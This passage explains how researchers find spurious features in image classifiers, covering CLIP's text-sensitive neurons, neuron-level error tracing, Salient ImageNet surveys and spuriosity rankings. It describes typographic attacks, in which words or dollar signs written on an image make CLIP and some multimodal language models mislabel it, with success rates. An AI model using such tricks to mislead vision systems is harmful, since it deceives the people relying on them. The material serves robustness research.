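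Looking at pictures is only the first step in checking what a unit responds to. Olah and colleagues combined seven kinds of evidence for curve detectors in an early layer. For example, they drew artificial curves at different angles, rotated photographs to see whether the detector for the next angle took over, and set weights by hand to reproduce the behaviour. They concede that even this evidence doesn't rule out a rare second trigger. A baseball is such a trigger for a shark detector, and it may be too rare in the data to appear among the top-activating images.

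### Written words in CLIP

Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) found a different kind of misleading cue in CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, they studied the last convolutional layer of several versions of CLIP that process images with a ResNet. For each neuron, they examined feature visualisations, the images that activated it most, and the English words that activated it most when shown as pictures. In a sample of 50 neurons, they judged 76% to be interpretable, 18% polysemantic and 6% uninterpretable.

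Many neurons responded both to a thing and to its written name. One responded to photographs of spiders and of Spider-Man in costume, comic-book drawings of him, and the word "spider". By contrast, a person detector in InceptionV1 responded to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings or text.

Under the definition by parts, a word printed on a picture is a spurious feature because it is not part of the object. It is not a look-alike cue, because the word "spider" looks nothing like a spider. CLIP presumably learned to associate the word with the animal because words in web pictures often match the captions.

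OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* describes an attack that uses text to make CLIP misclassify an image. Neuron 1330 responds to piggy banks and to rows of dollar signs. Dollar signs printed over a photograph of a dog activate the neuron, which counts as evidence for "piggy bank", so the model labels the dog a piggy bank. Goh and colleagues credit Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, with proposing text-based attacks after the team discovered that the model used text to classify images.

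Goh and colleagues measured the effect on a classifier that computes ImageNet class scores as a weighted sum of CLIP's features. They printed a short text at the same eight places on 1,000 validation images and counted how often this changed the top class to the target class. Without added text, the classifier labelled 74.2% of images correctly. The table shows four of the attacks.

| Text added | Target class | Pixels changed | Success rate |
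|---|---|---|---|
| "trash" | waste container | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| "shark" | great white shark | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| "meow" | Siamese cat | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| three dollar signs | piggy bank | 6.99% | 36.4% |

The most successful attacks had a success rate of 97%. When the word "iPod" was printed over a picture of a meerkat, the classifier assigned "iPod" a probability of 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%. Handwritten labels on everyday objects also often worked, so an attack can require only pen and paper.

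The team found "trash", "meow" and the dollar signs by looking for neurons that were sensitive to text. They found "shark" without inspecting neurons, by trying out short class names, which also produced "pizza", "rifle" and "iPod". That search could not have found "trash", "meow" or the dollar signs, because none of them is the name of an ImageNet class.

The inspection also exposed social associations. OpenAI lists a neuron for the Middle East associated with terrorism, and another that responds to both dark-skinned people and gorillas. Goh and colleagues found that CLIP matches the phrase "I feel pressured" partly through a neuron for Asian culture, and they suspect that the model relies on spurious correlations when matching captions about emotions. They didn't measure how often these associations lead to a wrong label.

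### How common the errors with words are

Goh and colleagues selected texts that worked, so their success rates don't show how vulnerable a typical model is. Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025), in *SCAM*, addressed this with 1,162 photographs, each showing an object next to a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word. They also made a copy of each photograph and painted over the word in the note's colour. The note covers the same area in both versions, so the main difference is the word. Each model then had to choose between the object's name and the word on the note.

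The words in the photographs reduced accuracy by about 26 percentage points on average across 99 models similar to CLIP. OpenAI's original CLIP models did much worse. One fell from 99.2% to 33.9%, choosing the written word about two times out of three. Larger models were not noticeably safer, but the training data mattered a lot. Accuracy on the photographs with words ranged from 68% to 92% among versions of one architecture trained on different datasets.

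Westerhoff and colleagues also tested multimodal language models, some of which use a CLIP model to process images. LLaVA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, which use an OpenAI CLIP model, lost about 40 points. A 34-billion-parameter version lost 14 points, so a larger language model seems to compensate for part of the weakness. GPT-4o lost less than 3 points. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results may not hold for newer ones.

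It remains unclear whether the parts of CLIP that respond to text cause the errors. *Dyslexify* (2025) reports that a simple classifier using only CLIP's final layer could identify the word printed on an image with over 99% accuracy in every model tested. This proves that the final layer contains this information, but not that the information changes CLIP's prediction.

Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, tested this by intervening in five CLIP vision transformers. Each layer of a transformer has several attention heads, which work in parallel and collect information from different patches of the picture. The researchers trained a sparse network to split each head's output into separate features. In some heads, these features responded to pictures that had little in common except writing, and mainly to the patches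 that contained it. They then stopped those heads from passing information from the patches to the model's summary of the image.

Disabling the heads raised average accuracy from 55.1% to 70.8% on a set of photographs with misleading words, which is good evidence that the heads cause many of the errors. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell only from 81.5% to 81.1%, so the heads seem to contribute very little to recognising objects.

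## Tracing a misclassified image to the units behind it

In the case studies above, researchers first examined what a network had learned, then looked for images that would fool it. They can also start from a misclassified image and work back to the units that produced the wrong label.

An apparent misclassification may be a labeling error, so the label should be checked first. In *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), human raters reviewed predictions that counted as mistakes under ImageNet's labels and judged a significant fraction of them correct. Other errors are real but don't involve a spurious feature. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) sorts errors into types that include overlapping classes, photographs of several objects, confusion between very similar classes, and spurious correlation. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) gives an example of spurious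 correlation in a photograph of a desk with a monitor and a mouse. The scene suggests a desktop computer, but there is none in the picture.

### A worked example

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph of a fountain as "fireboat". In this invented example, the penultimate layer has only three neurons, which respond to water jets, stone basins and ships' hulls. The fountain and fireboat classes have equal biases, so the biases don't affect which of the two scores higher.

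| Neuron | Activation | Weight to "fireboat" | Weight to "fountain" | Contribution to "fireboat" | Contribution to "fountain" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water jet | 4.0 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 5.60 | 3.20 | +2.40 |
| Stone basin | 1.5 | −0.3 | 1.0 | −0.45 | 1.50 | −1.95 |
| Hull | 0.2 | 1.5 | −0.2 | 0.30 | −0.04 | +0.34 |
| Logit | | | | 5.45 | 4.66 | +0.79 |

"Fireboat" wins by 0.79, and the last column shows each neuron's share of that gap. The jet neuron makes the largest contribution to both classes. It favours "fireboat" only because its weight to that class is larger, so one has to compare the two classes instead of looking at the winner alone.

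Setting the jet neuron to zero leaves logits of −0.15 for "fireboat" and 1.46 for "fountain", so the prediction changes to "fountain". Setting the hull neuron to zero only narrows the lead of "fireboat" to 0.45. Reducing the jet neuron's activation to anything below about 2.7 would be enough to give "fountain" the higher logit.

The jet is not the only possible culprit, though. If the basin neuron had an activation of 2.2 instead of 1.5, "fountain" would win by 0.12. One could just as well blame the error on a weak response to the basin. The arithmetic shows which changes would have corrected the label, but choosing one of them as the cause takes more evidence:

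- **View the unit.** "Water jet" is a name that somebody gave the neuron. Its top-activating images, its feature visualisation and its heat map on this photograph should all agree with the name. On this photograph, the neuron might be responding to a white statue.
- **Edit the image.** If someone paints out the jet and leaves the basin, the neuron's activation should fall and the label should change to "fountain". Setting one neuron to zero is not equivalent, because removing the jet from the picture would usually change other neurons too.
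- **Repeat on other images.** If the explanation is right, the network should also mislabel other fountains with large jets, and do better on fountains without them. For real classifiers, Neuhaus and colleagues documented the water jet as a spurious feature of "fireboat".

Viewing the unit also helps locate the fault. If the neuron responded to a real jet of water, it worked correctly and the problem is its weight to "fireboat". If it responded to a statue, something that looks like a jet activated it.

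### Fewer neurons to inspect

A real penultimate layer may have 2,048 neurons, and the gap between two classes may be the sum of hundreds of small differences. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, made the sum shorter. They kept a trained ResNet-50 unchanged up to its penultimate layer and fitted new weights from there to the classes, so as to minimise

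prediction error + λ × [ (1 − α)/2 × Σ w² + α × Σ |w| ]

The part in brackets is a penalty on the weights w. Its second term, the sum of their absolute values, pushes many weights to exactly zero, which removes the corresponding neurons from the class's score. The number α sets the balance between the two terms, and a larger λ removes more neurons. Wong and colleagues fitted a series of such layers and chose the sparsest one whose accuracy on held-out images was within 5% of the best.

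Each ImageNet class then depended on about 20 to 30 neurons. Accuracy fell from 74.03% to 72.24%, and a robust ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 61.23% to 59.99%.

Looking only at the largest weights of the ordinary network does not give the same benefit, because much of the evidence lies in other neurons. When Wong and colleagues restricted the ordinary last layer to the ten neurons with the largest weights for each class, its accuracy dropped to 58.46%. With only the other neurons, it still reached 55.22%. The sparse layer reached 69.78% with only its top ten neurons and 10.84% without them.

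They also tested whether people understand the sparse version better. Crowd workers saw visualisations of five neurons that a robust network used for an unnamed class, along with their weights, and chose which of three photographs matched them best. The correct answer was the photograph to which the network assigned the highest probability for that class. Workers chose it in 63% of tasks with the sparse layer and 36% with the ordinary layer, the latter being about what guessing would give. The advantage remained when the correct photograph showed some other class (57% against 31%), which suggests that the workers were following the network's features and not just recognising an object.

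For misclassified images, Wong and colleagues ranked the neurons by the same difference as in the fountain table:

(w_predicted,j − w_true,j) × a_j

For over 30% of the sparse network's errors, setting a single neuron to zero restored the correct label. In the robust network used for the human studies, the top-ranked neuron alone accounted for 26% of the errors (5,673 images).

The researchers then showed workers 1,330 of these images without class names, each with visualisations of two neurons: the one that most favoured the true class and the one that most favoured the wrong class. Workers said the wrong-class neuron matched the image in 71% of cases, and they preferred it to the true-class neuron in 60%. When a randomly chosen neuron replaced it, the figures were 17% and 11%.

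In most of these cases, the neuron behind the error responded to something that people could also see. That feature isn't necessarily spurious, because if a photograph shows two objects and its ImageNet label covers only one, a neuron for a core feature of the other object would produce the same result. The study also leaves out the roughly three quarters of errors that no single top-ranked neuron explains.

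A more basic limitation is that the sparse network is a different classifier from the one people would use. Wong and colleagues could consistently change the sparse network's label to "snorkel" by adding water to photographs of other objects, but the same edits changed the ordinary network's label only in some cases. In another of their studies, workers judged a smaller share of visual patterns to be spurious for the sparse layer than for the ordinary one. The sparse layer may therefore leave out some of the original network's spurious features.

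Later work has reduced the number of weights further. *Enhancing Uncertainty Estimation and Interpretability via Bayesian Non-negative Decision Layer* (2025) reports 75.7% accuracy on ImageNet with 0.24% of the last layer's weights, which would be about five weights per class in a layer of 2,048 neurons. It also reports generally higher accuracy than Wong and colleagues' method at the same sparsity.

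*VisionLogic* (Geng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) avoids retraining. For each image, it ranks the neurons by their contribution to the predicted class and adds them one at a time, updating the logits of all classes, until the original prediction appears. This typically took one neuron in a ResNet-50 and three in a vision transformer. In the fountain example, the jet neuron alone would be enough, because it adds 5.60 to "fireboat" and 3.20 to "fountain". But a neuron that is sufficient by this test may not be necessary, because the remaining neurons might produce the same label without it.

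To find out what activates a selected neuron, Geng and colleagues blur regions of the photograph, starting where the neuron's heat map is strongest, until the neuron's activation falls below a threshold. This test gives better evidence than a heat map alone, though they concede that the blur itself may affect the neuron's activation.

In a test of the explanations, 465 people studied examples and then predicted the network's output on new images. On huskies and wolves, which tested whether people could detect a bias, participants given the explanations scored 25% higher than those given no explanation. On kit foxes and red foxes, which tested whether people could understand the network's failures, they scored 2% lower, and the other methods did no better. The method may identify the right neurons without helping people foresee errors.

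In layers further from the output, neurons' contributions don't add up exactly. For these layers, *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) ranks neurons with Integrated Gradients and then generates an image of what the top-ranked neurons respond to.

### Patterns across many errors

A single error may be a coincidence, so it helps to look for visual features that many errors share. *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (2020) introduces a method for this called Barlow. It takes the features from a separate robust model, whose neurons are easier to interpret than those of the classifier being tested.

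1. The analyst collects images that share a true label or a predicted label and marks each one as a success or a failure of the classifier.
2. The robust model processes the same images, and the program records the activations of its penultimate layer.
3. The program keeps the neurons whose activations have the most mutual information with failure, meaning that knowing the activation reduces the uncertainty about whether the classifier failed. In symbols, I(A; F) = H(F) − H(F | A), where H(F) is the uncertainty about failure and H(F | A) is what remains of it once the activation A is known.
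4. It fits a decision tree, a series of questions such as "Is this neuron's activation above 0.8?" that sorts the images into groups, the leaves of the tree.
5. The analyst picks out leaves with an unusually high error rate and looks at visualisations and top-activating images of the neurons that define them.

In another invented case, a classifier mislabels 130 of 1,300 fountains, or 10%. One leaf contains the 200 images with a strong response to water jets, and 90 of those are errors. Its error rate is therefore 45%, and it accounts for 69% of all the errors. Both numbers matter, since a leaf with three images and three errors would have an error rate of 100% but account for only about 2% of the errors.

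On ImageNet, the features that Barlow linked to failures included buckles for "purse", greenery for "monastery" and dog collars for "Rhodesian ridgeback". Greenery and collars are spurious by the definition used here, but a buckle is often part of a purse. The visualisations helped people understand the features, and the findings helped engineers with debugging.

The tree only shows that errors and features occur together. Photographs of monasteries with a lot of greenery may also show the building from further away, and the distance might cause the errors. The neurons also belong to another network, so the classifier under test may have no greenery detector. Identifying the cause would still require finding the corresponding units in the classifier or changing the greenery in the photographs.

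*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) doesn't use neurons at all. It represents each test image as a list of numbers computed by a vision-language model, which handles both pictures and text. It then subtracts the average for the image's class, which is meant to remove the object and leave its surroundings. The program clusters the results, and a generative model describes each cluster in five words. This makes it easy to see under which conditions a classifier fails, but not which cue it relied on.

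*CB-SLICE* (2026) stays closer to the cause of errors by grouping them according to the model's own intermediate predictions of named concepts. One test model added two handwritten digits. For the pair 0 and 2 it answered 0, and its concept predictions "no 2 on the right" and "0 on the right" showed that it had misread the second digit. For the pair 2 and 2, the fault was in the last step from concepts to answer, because the training set had too few such pairs. The first error is like a statue setting off the jet detector, and the second is like a fountain's jet having too large a weight. The method requires a model that predicts named concepts, which most classifiers don't do.

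*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) instead traces an error to the training images, ranking them by how much one more training step on each would be expected to worsen the error. When a model labelled a sheep "dog", one of the two most harmful images showed a dalmatian that looked like the sheep. The other showed a dog and a sheep together, and the influence came from the part with the dog. The error may therefore involve both resemblance and co-occurrence.

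### Editing a photograph to change one neuron

Painting a jet out of a photograph by hand is slow, and you have to know beforehand that the jet matters. *DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2023) uses the neuron to determine the edit. It uses Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model that produces realistic images by starting with random noise and removing it in small steps, guided by a text prompt.

Given a photograph, the program first finds the starting noise and settings with which the diffusion model reproduces it. It then adjusts these over about 20 rounds to raise or lower one neuron in the classifier's penultimate layer. A second program outlines the object, and a penalty keeps that region close to the original:

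maximise a_j(x) − c × (change inside the object's outline)

Here x is the edited image, a_j(x) is the neuron's activation on it, and c is the strength of the penalty. To lower the neuron's activation, the program reverses the sign of a_j(x). Augustin and colleagues call the edited images neuron counterfactuals. Because the generator has learned from a huge number of photographs, the edits look much more natural than ordinary feature visualisations, and the classifier doesn't need to be robust.

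They tried this on neurons of a ResNet-50 that Singla and Feizi had labelled as spurious. For a neuron linked to "fiddler crab", raising the activation added sand around the crab, and lowering it removed the sand. Dry grass appeared and disappeared in the same way for "prairie chicken". The classifier's confidence in the class changed greatly even though the animals hardly changed. Singla and Feizi's visualisations had activated the neurons more strongly, but with artificial-looking patterns that mostly reduced the confidence.

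Augustin and colleagues take the changes in confidence as a strong sign that sand and dry grass are harmful spurious features. That goes a little too far, since the crab is still in the picture, and a cue that helps a classifier recognise a crab might not be enough to produce that label without one. In a more direct test, they started from images of a fireboat and an alligator and increased the activation of a combination of neurons linked to "great white shark". Only the surface of the water changed noticeably, and no part of a shark appeared, yet the classifier's answer became "great white shark".

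They also measured where in the edited images the neurons responded. For four neurons labelled spurious, 77–86% of the heat map lay outside the object, compared with 31–50% for four core neurons. This difference is in the expected direction, but the sample is only eight neurons, and the penalty favours changes to the background, which raises the figures for both groups.

The same program can change a misclassified photograph until the classifier gives the right label. A version of CLIP labelled 14% of ImageNet's validation images of viaducts "steel arch bridge". The corrected images differed from the originals mainly in the shape of the arches, so the model seems to separate the two classes by shape instead of by whether the bridge is stone or steel. Augustin and colleagues edited images that a much more accurate network (90.05% on ImageNet) had misclassified, and found that most of the errors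 came from ambiguous or wrong labels.

If the diffusion model has never learned to draw the cue, the search may miss the flaw, and a bad outline can protect the wrong part of the picture from editing. An edit may also change more than one thing. For example, adding sand around a crab may also change the lighting. It is therefore safer to confirm the result on real photographs.

Several newer methods build on generating images for a unit. *DEXTER* (2025) also uses a diffusion model to maximise the activation of neurons from Singla and Feizi's study, but it steers the model through text and makes new images instead of editing existing ones. It covered 15 classes whose five most important features were all spurious and 15 where they were all core. Its images matched the marked features more reliably than those of an earlier diffusion method. Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based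 Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, let users switch named concepts on and off. Their classifier is part of the image generator, so the edits explain that classifier rather than an existing one.

In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) change the network's internal representation directly. They raise or lower one feature of a sparse autoencoder and use a decoder to turn the altered representation back into an image. To test whether the resulting images explain a feature, they ask a language model, GPT-5.6-Terra, which of two similar photographs activates the feature more.

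For features of the vision model DINOv3 on bird photographs, accuracy was 66.3% with top-activating images alone, 68.2% with the edited pictures added, and 73.0% with low-activation images added instead. On ImageNet, the edited pictures lowered accuracy from 74.7% to 71.4%, so they seem to help more with fine distinctions between similar birds than with ordinary objects. Gu and colleagues also excluded features that responded largely to backgrounds, so the test doesn't show how well the method would work for most spurious features.

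### Correct labels for the wrong reason

When an analyst starts from errors, every cue found is connected to a real mistake, and the analyst can test a proposed cause by checking whether removing it corrects the label. But errors are a biased sample of a classifier's behavior. Suppose the invented classifier receives a photograph of a real fireboat, with activations of 4.0 for the jet, 0 for the basin and 0.5 for the hull. The logits are 6.35 for "fireboat" and 3.10 for "fountain". The jet contributes 2.40 of the 3.25 gap, so the classifier relies mainly on the water and only a little on the boat. An analyst who looks only at errors would not examine this photograph, because its label is correct.

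Barlow has the same limitation. It can reveal that a classifier fails on fireboats without water jets only if the test set contains enough of them. If every fireboat in the test set is spraying water, the jet's presence doesn't vary, so its mutual information with the classifier's success or failure is zero.

Each neuron's contribution to a class score is just as easy to calculate for correct predictions. One can therefore look for spurious cues that haven't yet caused an error by checking, for each class, which neurons usually contribute most to its score and whether they respond to the object.

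## Surveys of single neurons across ImageNet

Singla and Feizi built Salient ImageNet by examining the neurons that contribute most to each class, whether or not the network makes mistakes on that class. Later studies extended the survey to all of ImageNet and used the labelled neurons to sort photographs by how strongly each one shows a spurious cue.

### Choosing and labelling the neurons

The survey examines a robust ResNet-50, because people can read the visualisations of its neurons more easily. Viewing all 2,048 neurons of the penultimate layer for every class would take far too long, so Singla and Feizi ranked them by importance:

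importance of neuron j for class k = w_kj × (average of a_j over the training images that the network assigns to class k)

This is the neuron's average contribution to the class's logit. Singla and Feizi kept the five most important neurons for each class.

To limit the cost, they started with 232 classes on which a standard or a robust ResNet-50 did particularly well or particularly badly, so the classes are not a random sample.

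Five crowd workers judged each pair of a class and a neuron. Of the images the network had assigned to the class, they saw the five that activated the neuron most. They also saw heat maps and feature attacks, which amplify what the neuron responds to in a photograph, along with the definition of the class and three example photographs. The workers decided whether the neuron focused on the main object, a separate object or the background, and explained why. If most of them chose a separate object or the background, the neuron counted as spurious for that class.

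The workers had to base their answers on the heat maps and use the feature attacks only when a heat map covered several things. In their explanations, they mention the "highlighted" pictures more than 1,200 times and the "amplified" ones 29 times. The labels therefore depend mostly on where a neuron is active, and much less on what the feature attacks show.

The workers judged 160 of the 1,160 pairs to be spurious, and these affected 93 of the 232 classes. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seat belt", all five neurons were spurious. Some cues were spurious for two classes. For example, a neuron for tree branches was spurious for both the titi, a monkey, and the junco, a bird.

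Each label was based on only five images, so Singla and Feizi checked whether the labels held for more. For each spurious neuron, they took the 65 training images of the class that activated it most, about 5% of the class. Workers compared the heat maps of the five highest-activating and five lowest-activating of these images. For 152 of the 160 neurons (95%), most workers answered that the heat maps in both groups highlighted the same thing. Salient ImageNet contains 52,521 images collected this way, and the neurons' heat maps mark the images' core and spurious regions.

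### Adding noise to the marked regions

The labels describe a robust network. To find out whether ordinary networks use the same regions, Singla and Feizi added random noise to them:

noisy image = x + σ × (z × m)

Here x is the image, z is random noise, m is the heat map with values from 0 to 1, and σ is the strength of the noise. The method uses noise instead of black patches because networks rarely see black patches in training and might fail on them for that reason alone. At σ = 0.25 the content of the region stays visible, so the prediction should ideally stay the same.

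A standard ResNet-50 seems to recognise drakes (male ducks) mainly by their surroundings. It correctly classifies 95.4% of the training images in the class "drake". Adding noise to a spurious region, such as the water, reduced accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while adding it to a core region, such as the bird's head, reduced accuracy by at most 4.6 points.

In 34 of the 93 affected classes, noise on some spurious region reduced accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on some core region. This is a fairly weak condition, because a class meets it with just one such pair of regions.

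Another problem is that the spurious regions often receive more noise in total, for instance because water covers more of the picture than a duck's head. Singla and Feizi therefore repeated the test with stronger noise on the core regions, so that the totals were similar. The table gives the loss of accuracy in points. For "drake", it shows the spurious region with the smallest loss and the core region with the largest.

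| Class | Spurious region, σ = 0.25 | Core region, σ = 0.25 | Core region, similar total noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drake | 41.5 | 4.6 | 16.9 |
| Ringlet (a butterfly) | 36.9 | 0.0 | 7.7 |
| House finch | 24.6 | 3.1 | 60.0 |
| Coucal (a bird) | 27.7 | 0.0 | 41.5 |
| Jacamar (a bird) | 21.5 | 0.0 | 38.5 |

Singla and Feizi report similar trends in both versions. This is true of 11 of the 15 classes they show in detail, but the result reverses for the house finch, the coucal and the jacamar, and the two losses are about equal for the bulbul. The second version isn't clearly fairer, since concentrating the same amount of noise in a small area may hide the object's details. The evidence is strongest for classes like "drake", where both versions give the same result.

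Singla and Feizi also averaged the results over classes for four standard networks: a ResNet-50, a wider ResNet and two EfficientNets. Accuracy fell by similar amounts whether the noise was on core or spurious regions. They concluded that these networks don't distinguish between the two, but results from a later version of the test contradict this.

### All 1,000 classes and a revised noise test

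Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022), in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, surveyed the remaining 768 classes with the same procedure. Workers judged 468 of the 3,840 new pairs to be spurious, bringing the total to 630 of 5,000 pairs, in 357 of the 1,000 classes. The spurious share was 12.2% among the new pairs and 13.8% among the original ones, so the unusual choice of the first 232 classes made little difference.

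One of the neurons probably responds to mountains. It is spurious for "Alpine ibex", "marmot" and "ski", but core for "valley" and "volcano".

The team also checked the labels more strictly, using the 260 images per class with the highest activations instead of 65. Workers confirmed that the heat maps kept marking the same thing for 96.5% of the core pairs but only 86.8% of the spurious ones, which left 83 spurious pairs unconfirmed. The project's website, Salient Imagenet, offers the dataset with five masks per image, one for each labelled neuron. Other researchers now use the labels as a reference. *DEXTER* and *LINE* (2026), for example, use them to evaluate automatic descriptions of neurons.

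Singla and colleagues identified three faults in the original noise test. It measured the effects of core and spurious noise on different sets of images, its spurious masks were less reliable than its core masks, and the two kinds of mask could overlap. Their revised test used the same images for both measurements. They enlarged the core masks, because these often covered only part of the object, and treated everything outside the enlarged masks as spurious.

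In all 42 models tested, noise on the core region reduced accuracy more than noise elsewhere. A standard ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 92.2% to 57.6% with noise on the core region and to 84.5% with noise outside it. On average, then, ordinary networks depend more on the object. The revised test measures something slightly different, though, because the enlarged mask also includes some of the object's immediate surroundings, and the area outside it includes parts of the picture that carry no cue. An average over all classes can also hide a class like "drake".

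The team compared models using the formula from the earlier RIVAL10 study, in which a higher value means greater dependence on the object. Convolutional networks averaged 0.41 and vision transformers 0.23. The lowest values, about 0.13, came from CLIP transformers not trained on ImageNet. Adversarial training reduced the average for ResNets from 0.44 to 0.38, which agrees with the RIVAL10 results on background sensitivity.

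Moayeri and colleagues, whose team overlaps with this one, later argued that noise is a poor basis for comparing models. Some networks, especially vision transformers, are trained on noisy images, so noise affects them less wherever in the image it is added. The researchers also found that the results depend too much on the noise settings.

### Training a network to use core regions

Singla and colleagues also used the masks for training. Ordinary training minimises the average error on the original images. Their method, Core Risk Minimization, minimises it on images with noise outside the core region:

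minimise the average of error(x + z × (1 − c), y)

Here c is the core mask, which is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, and y is the label. If no mask is available, c is 1 everywhere and the formula reduces to ordinary training. Adding noise to every image lowered ordinary accuracy, so the team left it out of randomly chosen batches. They also penalized the gradient outside the core region, which makes the network less sensitive to changes there.

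With both techniques, a ResNet-50's accuracy on images with noise outside the core region rose from 52.0% to 63.9%. Its accuracy on clean images was 75.0%, compared with 74.4% for ordinary training. Training used the same kind of noise as the test, so part of the gain may come only from learning to ignore noisy backgrounds. The results don't show whether the network would do better on real photos of a drake out of the water.

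### Sorting photographs by spuriosity

*Spuriosity Rankings* avoids artificial noise by comparing real photographs in which a cue is strong with others in which it is weak. Moayeri and colleagues define the spuriosity of an image x for a class c as

spuriosity(x, c) = (1 / |S(c)|) × Σ_i (a_i(x) − μ_ic) / σ_ic

The sum runs over S(c), the set of neurons labelled spurious for the class, and |S(c)| is the number of neurons in that set. The activation of neuron i on the image is a_i(x), and μ_ic and σ_ic are the average and standard deviation of its activations over the images of the class. Suppose "otter" has one spurious neuron, for water, with an average activation of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. A photograph with an activation of 3 has a spuriosity of 2, and one with an activation of 1.5 has a spuriosity of −1. Dividing by the standard deviation keeps neurons with large activations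 from dominating the average.

For each of the 357 affected classes, Moayeri and colleagues compared a model's accuracy on the ten validation images with the highest spuriosity and on the ten with the lowest. The difference is the spurious gap, which they measured in 89 models, including convolutional networks, vision transformers and versions of CLIP. Averaged over the classes, every model was about 10 to 30 percentage points less accurate on the low-spuriosity images.

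The neurons were labelled without using the networks being tested, so this is good evidence that cues found in one robust network also matter in others. It is weaker evidence about what causes any particular gap. An otter on land may be harder to recognise because the water is missing, or because the otter is further away or in an unusual pose.

### Whether the data or the training method matters more

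Moayeri and colleagues argue that reliance on spurious cues depends far more on what a model learns from than on how it is trained. They give several pieces of evidence:

- **Variation between classes.** The variance of the gap was 3.1 times larger across classes than across models.
- **Agreement between models.** The models tended to have large gaps for the same classes. The correlation between two models' gaps was 0.69 on average, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.
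- **Similar use of each region.** They greyed out, blurred or scrambled the regions marked by all 5,000 pairs. The resulting losses of accuracy in a ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer had a correlation of 0.72.

The first two results share a weakness because every model's gap for a class is measured on the same 20 photographs. If a class's ten low-spuriosity photographs happen to be blurry or badly labelled, all the models will do badly on them, and their gaps will agree for reasons unrelated to the cue. Chance alone also makes average gaps vary more between classes than between models, because a class's average depends on 20 photographs and a model's depends on 7,140.

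CLIP provides a more direct test because it learned from captioned web images instead of ImageNet. Its gaps agreed least with those of the other models. Without ImageNet training, it also did better on low-spuriosity images than its accuracy on high-spuriosity images would predict. Much of this advantage disappeared when researchers fitted a new last layer to ImageNet and left the rest of the network unchanged. These results support the argument about data. However, CLIP's advantage here conflicts with the noise test, in which CLIP transformers did worst, so a ranking of models by reliance on spurious cues depends heavily on the test.

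There is also evidence that training methods matter. In *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025) compared vision transformers that had the same design but were trained differently. These networks can process a picture with some of its 196 patches missing, so the researchers removed one patch at a time and recorded how much the network's confidence in the correct class fell. They divided the average effect of the patches outside a box around the object by the average effect of those inside it. A ratio above 1 suggests that the network relies more on the surroundings than on the object. A second version of the measure compares only the most influential patch outside the box with the most influential one inside it, to catch small cues such as a watermark.

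The training method substantially affected how much the networks relied on the surroundings, but some classes contained many images for which several models all relied on the surroundings. The two studies are therefore compatible. The data may largely determine which classes have a problem, while training affects how serious it is. The patch test probably underestimates cues that fill much of a picture, because removing one patch of water leaves a lot of water in other patches.

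### Cues that mislead and cues that help

In 15.7% of the 357 classes, the average gap was reversed, so models did worse when the cue was strong. This can happen when a cue is more closely tied to another class. The car body in photographs labelled "car wheel" is one such cue, and the gap for that class was 54.2 points.

Moayeri and colleagues looked at the images with the highest spuriosity in the classes with the most strongly reversed gaps. Many showed several objects, and sometimes another object, such as a monitor or a spider, was more prominent than the labeled one. Ranking images by spuriosity can therefore help find doubtful labels. In some cases, cropping the image to the region that activates the core neurons removes the competing object.

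Singla and colleagues compared images that the robust ResNet-50 had wrongly assigned to a class with images it had correctly assigned to the same class. In 84 of 324 classes, the wrongly assigned images activated the spurious neurons more and the core neurons less, as one would expect if the spurious features were causing the errors. In one case, what looked like a cloudy sky apparently led the network to label a fireboat "airship".

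In 17 classes the spurious neurons were instead more active on the correctly assigned images. A flame, for example, helped the network recognise a matchstick that was mostly outside the picture. The remaining 223 classes fit neither pattern. These averages don't prove what caused any single error, but they suggest that removing every spurious cue would also make the network misclassify some images it now gets right.

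### Retraining the last layer

Moayeri and colleagues also used the ranking to repair models. They took the 100 training images with the lowest spuriosity from each of the 357 classes and retrained only the last layer of five models on them. The reasoning is that a network usually already has neurons that respond to the object, but gives too much weight to the cue. In the fountain example, retraining would correct the weights of the jet and basin neurons without changing what either one detects. Because only the last layer's weights change, retraining takes minutes on a single graphics processor.

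Retraining stopped once the gap fell below 5 points, to keep the models from adapting too closely to the unusual images. The gap shrank by 10 to 20 points, while accuracy on the full validation set fell by 1 to 3 points. The choice of images mattered, because retraining on 100 randomly chosen images per class did not have this effect.

The gap narrowed partly because the retrained models became less accurate on images with a strong cue, so the smaller gap is not purely an improvement. That loss may be acceptable if classifying otters on land matters as much as classifying otters in water. The retraining also needs a reliable set of labelled neurons, and it can't correct reliance on cues the survey missed.

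### What one robust network and five neurons can miss

Moayeri and colleagues defend using a single robust network by arguing that any network trained on the same data will find the most predictive patterns. They add that adversarial training increases reliance on spurious features, so a robust network is more likely to overlook core features than spurious ones. The gaps in all 89 models support their argument for the cues that were discovered, but can't reveal cues that other networks use and the robust one doesn't. Fine textures could plausibly be such cues, since adversarial training discourages reliance on small changes to pixels.

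A cue that transfers on average may still affect individual networks very differently. For "three-toed sloth", adding noise to one spurious background region reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy by 64.6 points and CLIP's from 67.7% to zero. A vision transformer trained on ImageNet lost only 4.6 points. Some of this difference may come from how well each network tolerates noise in general, but anyone checking a particular classifier would still need to test the cue on it.

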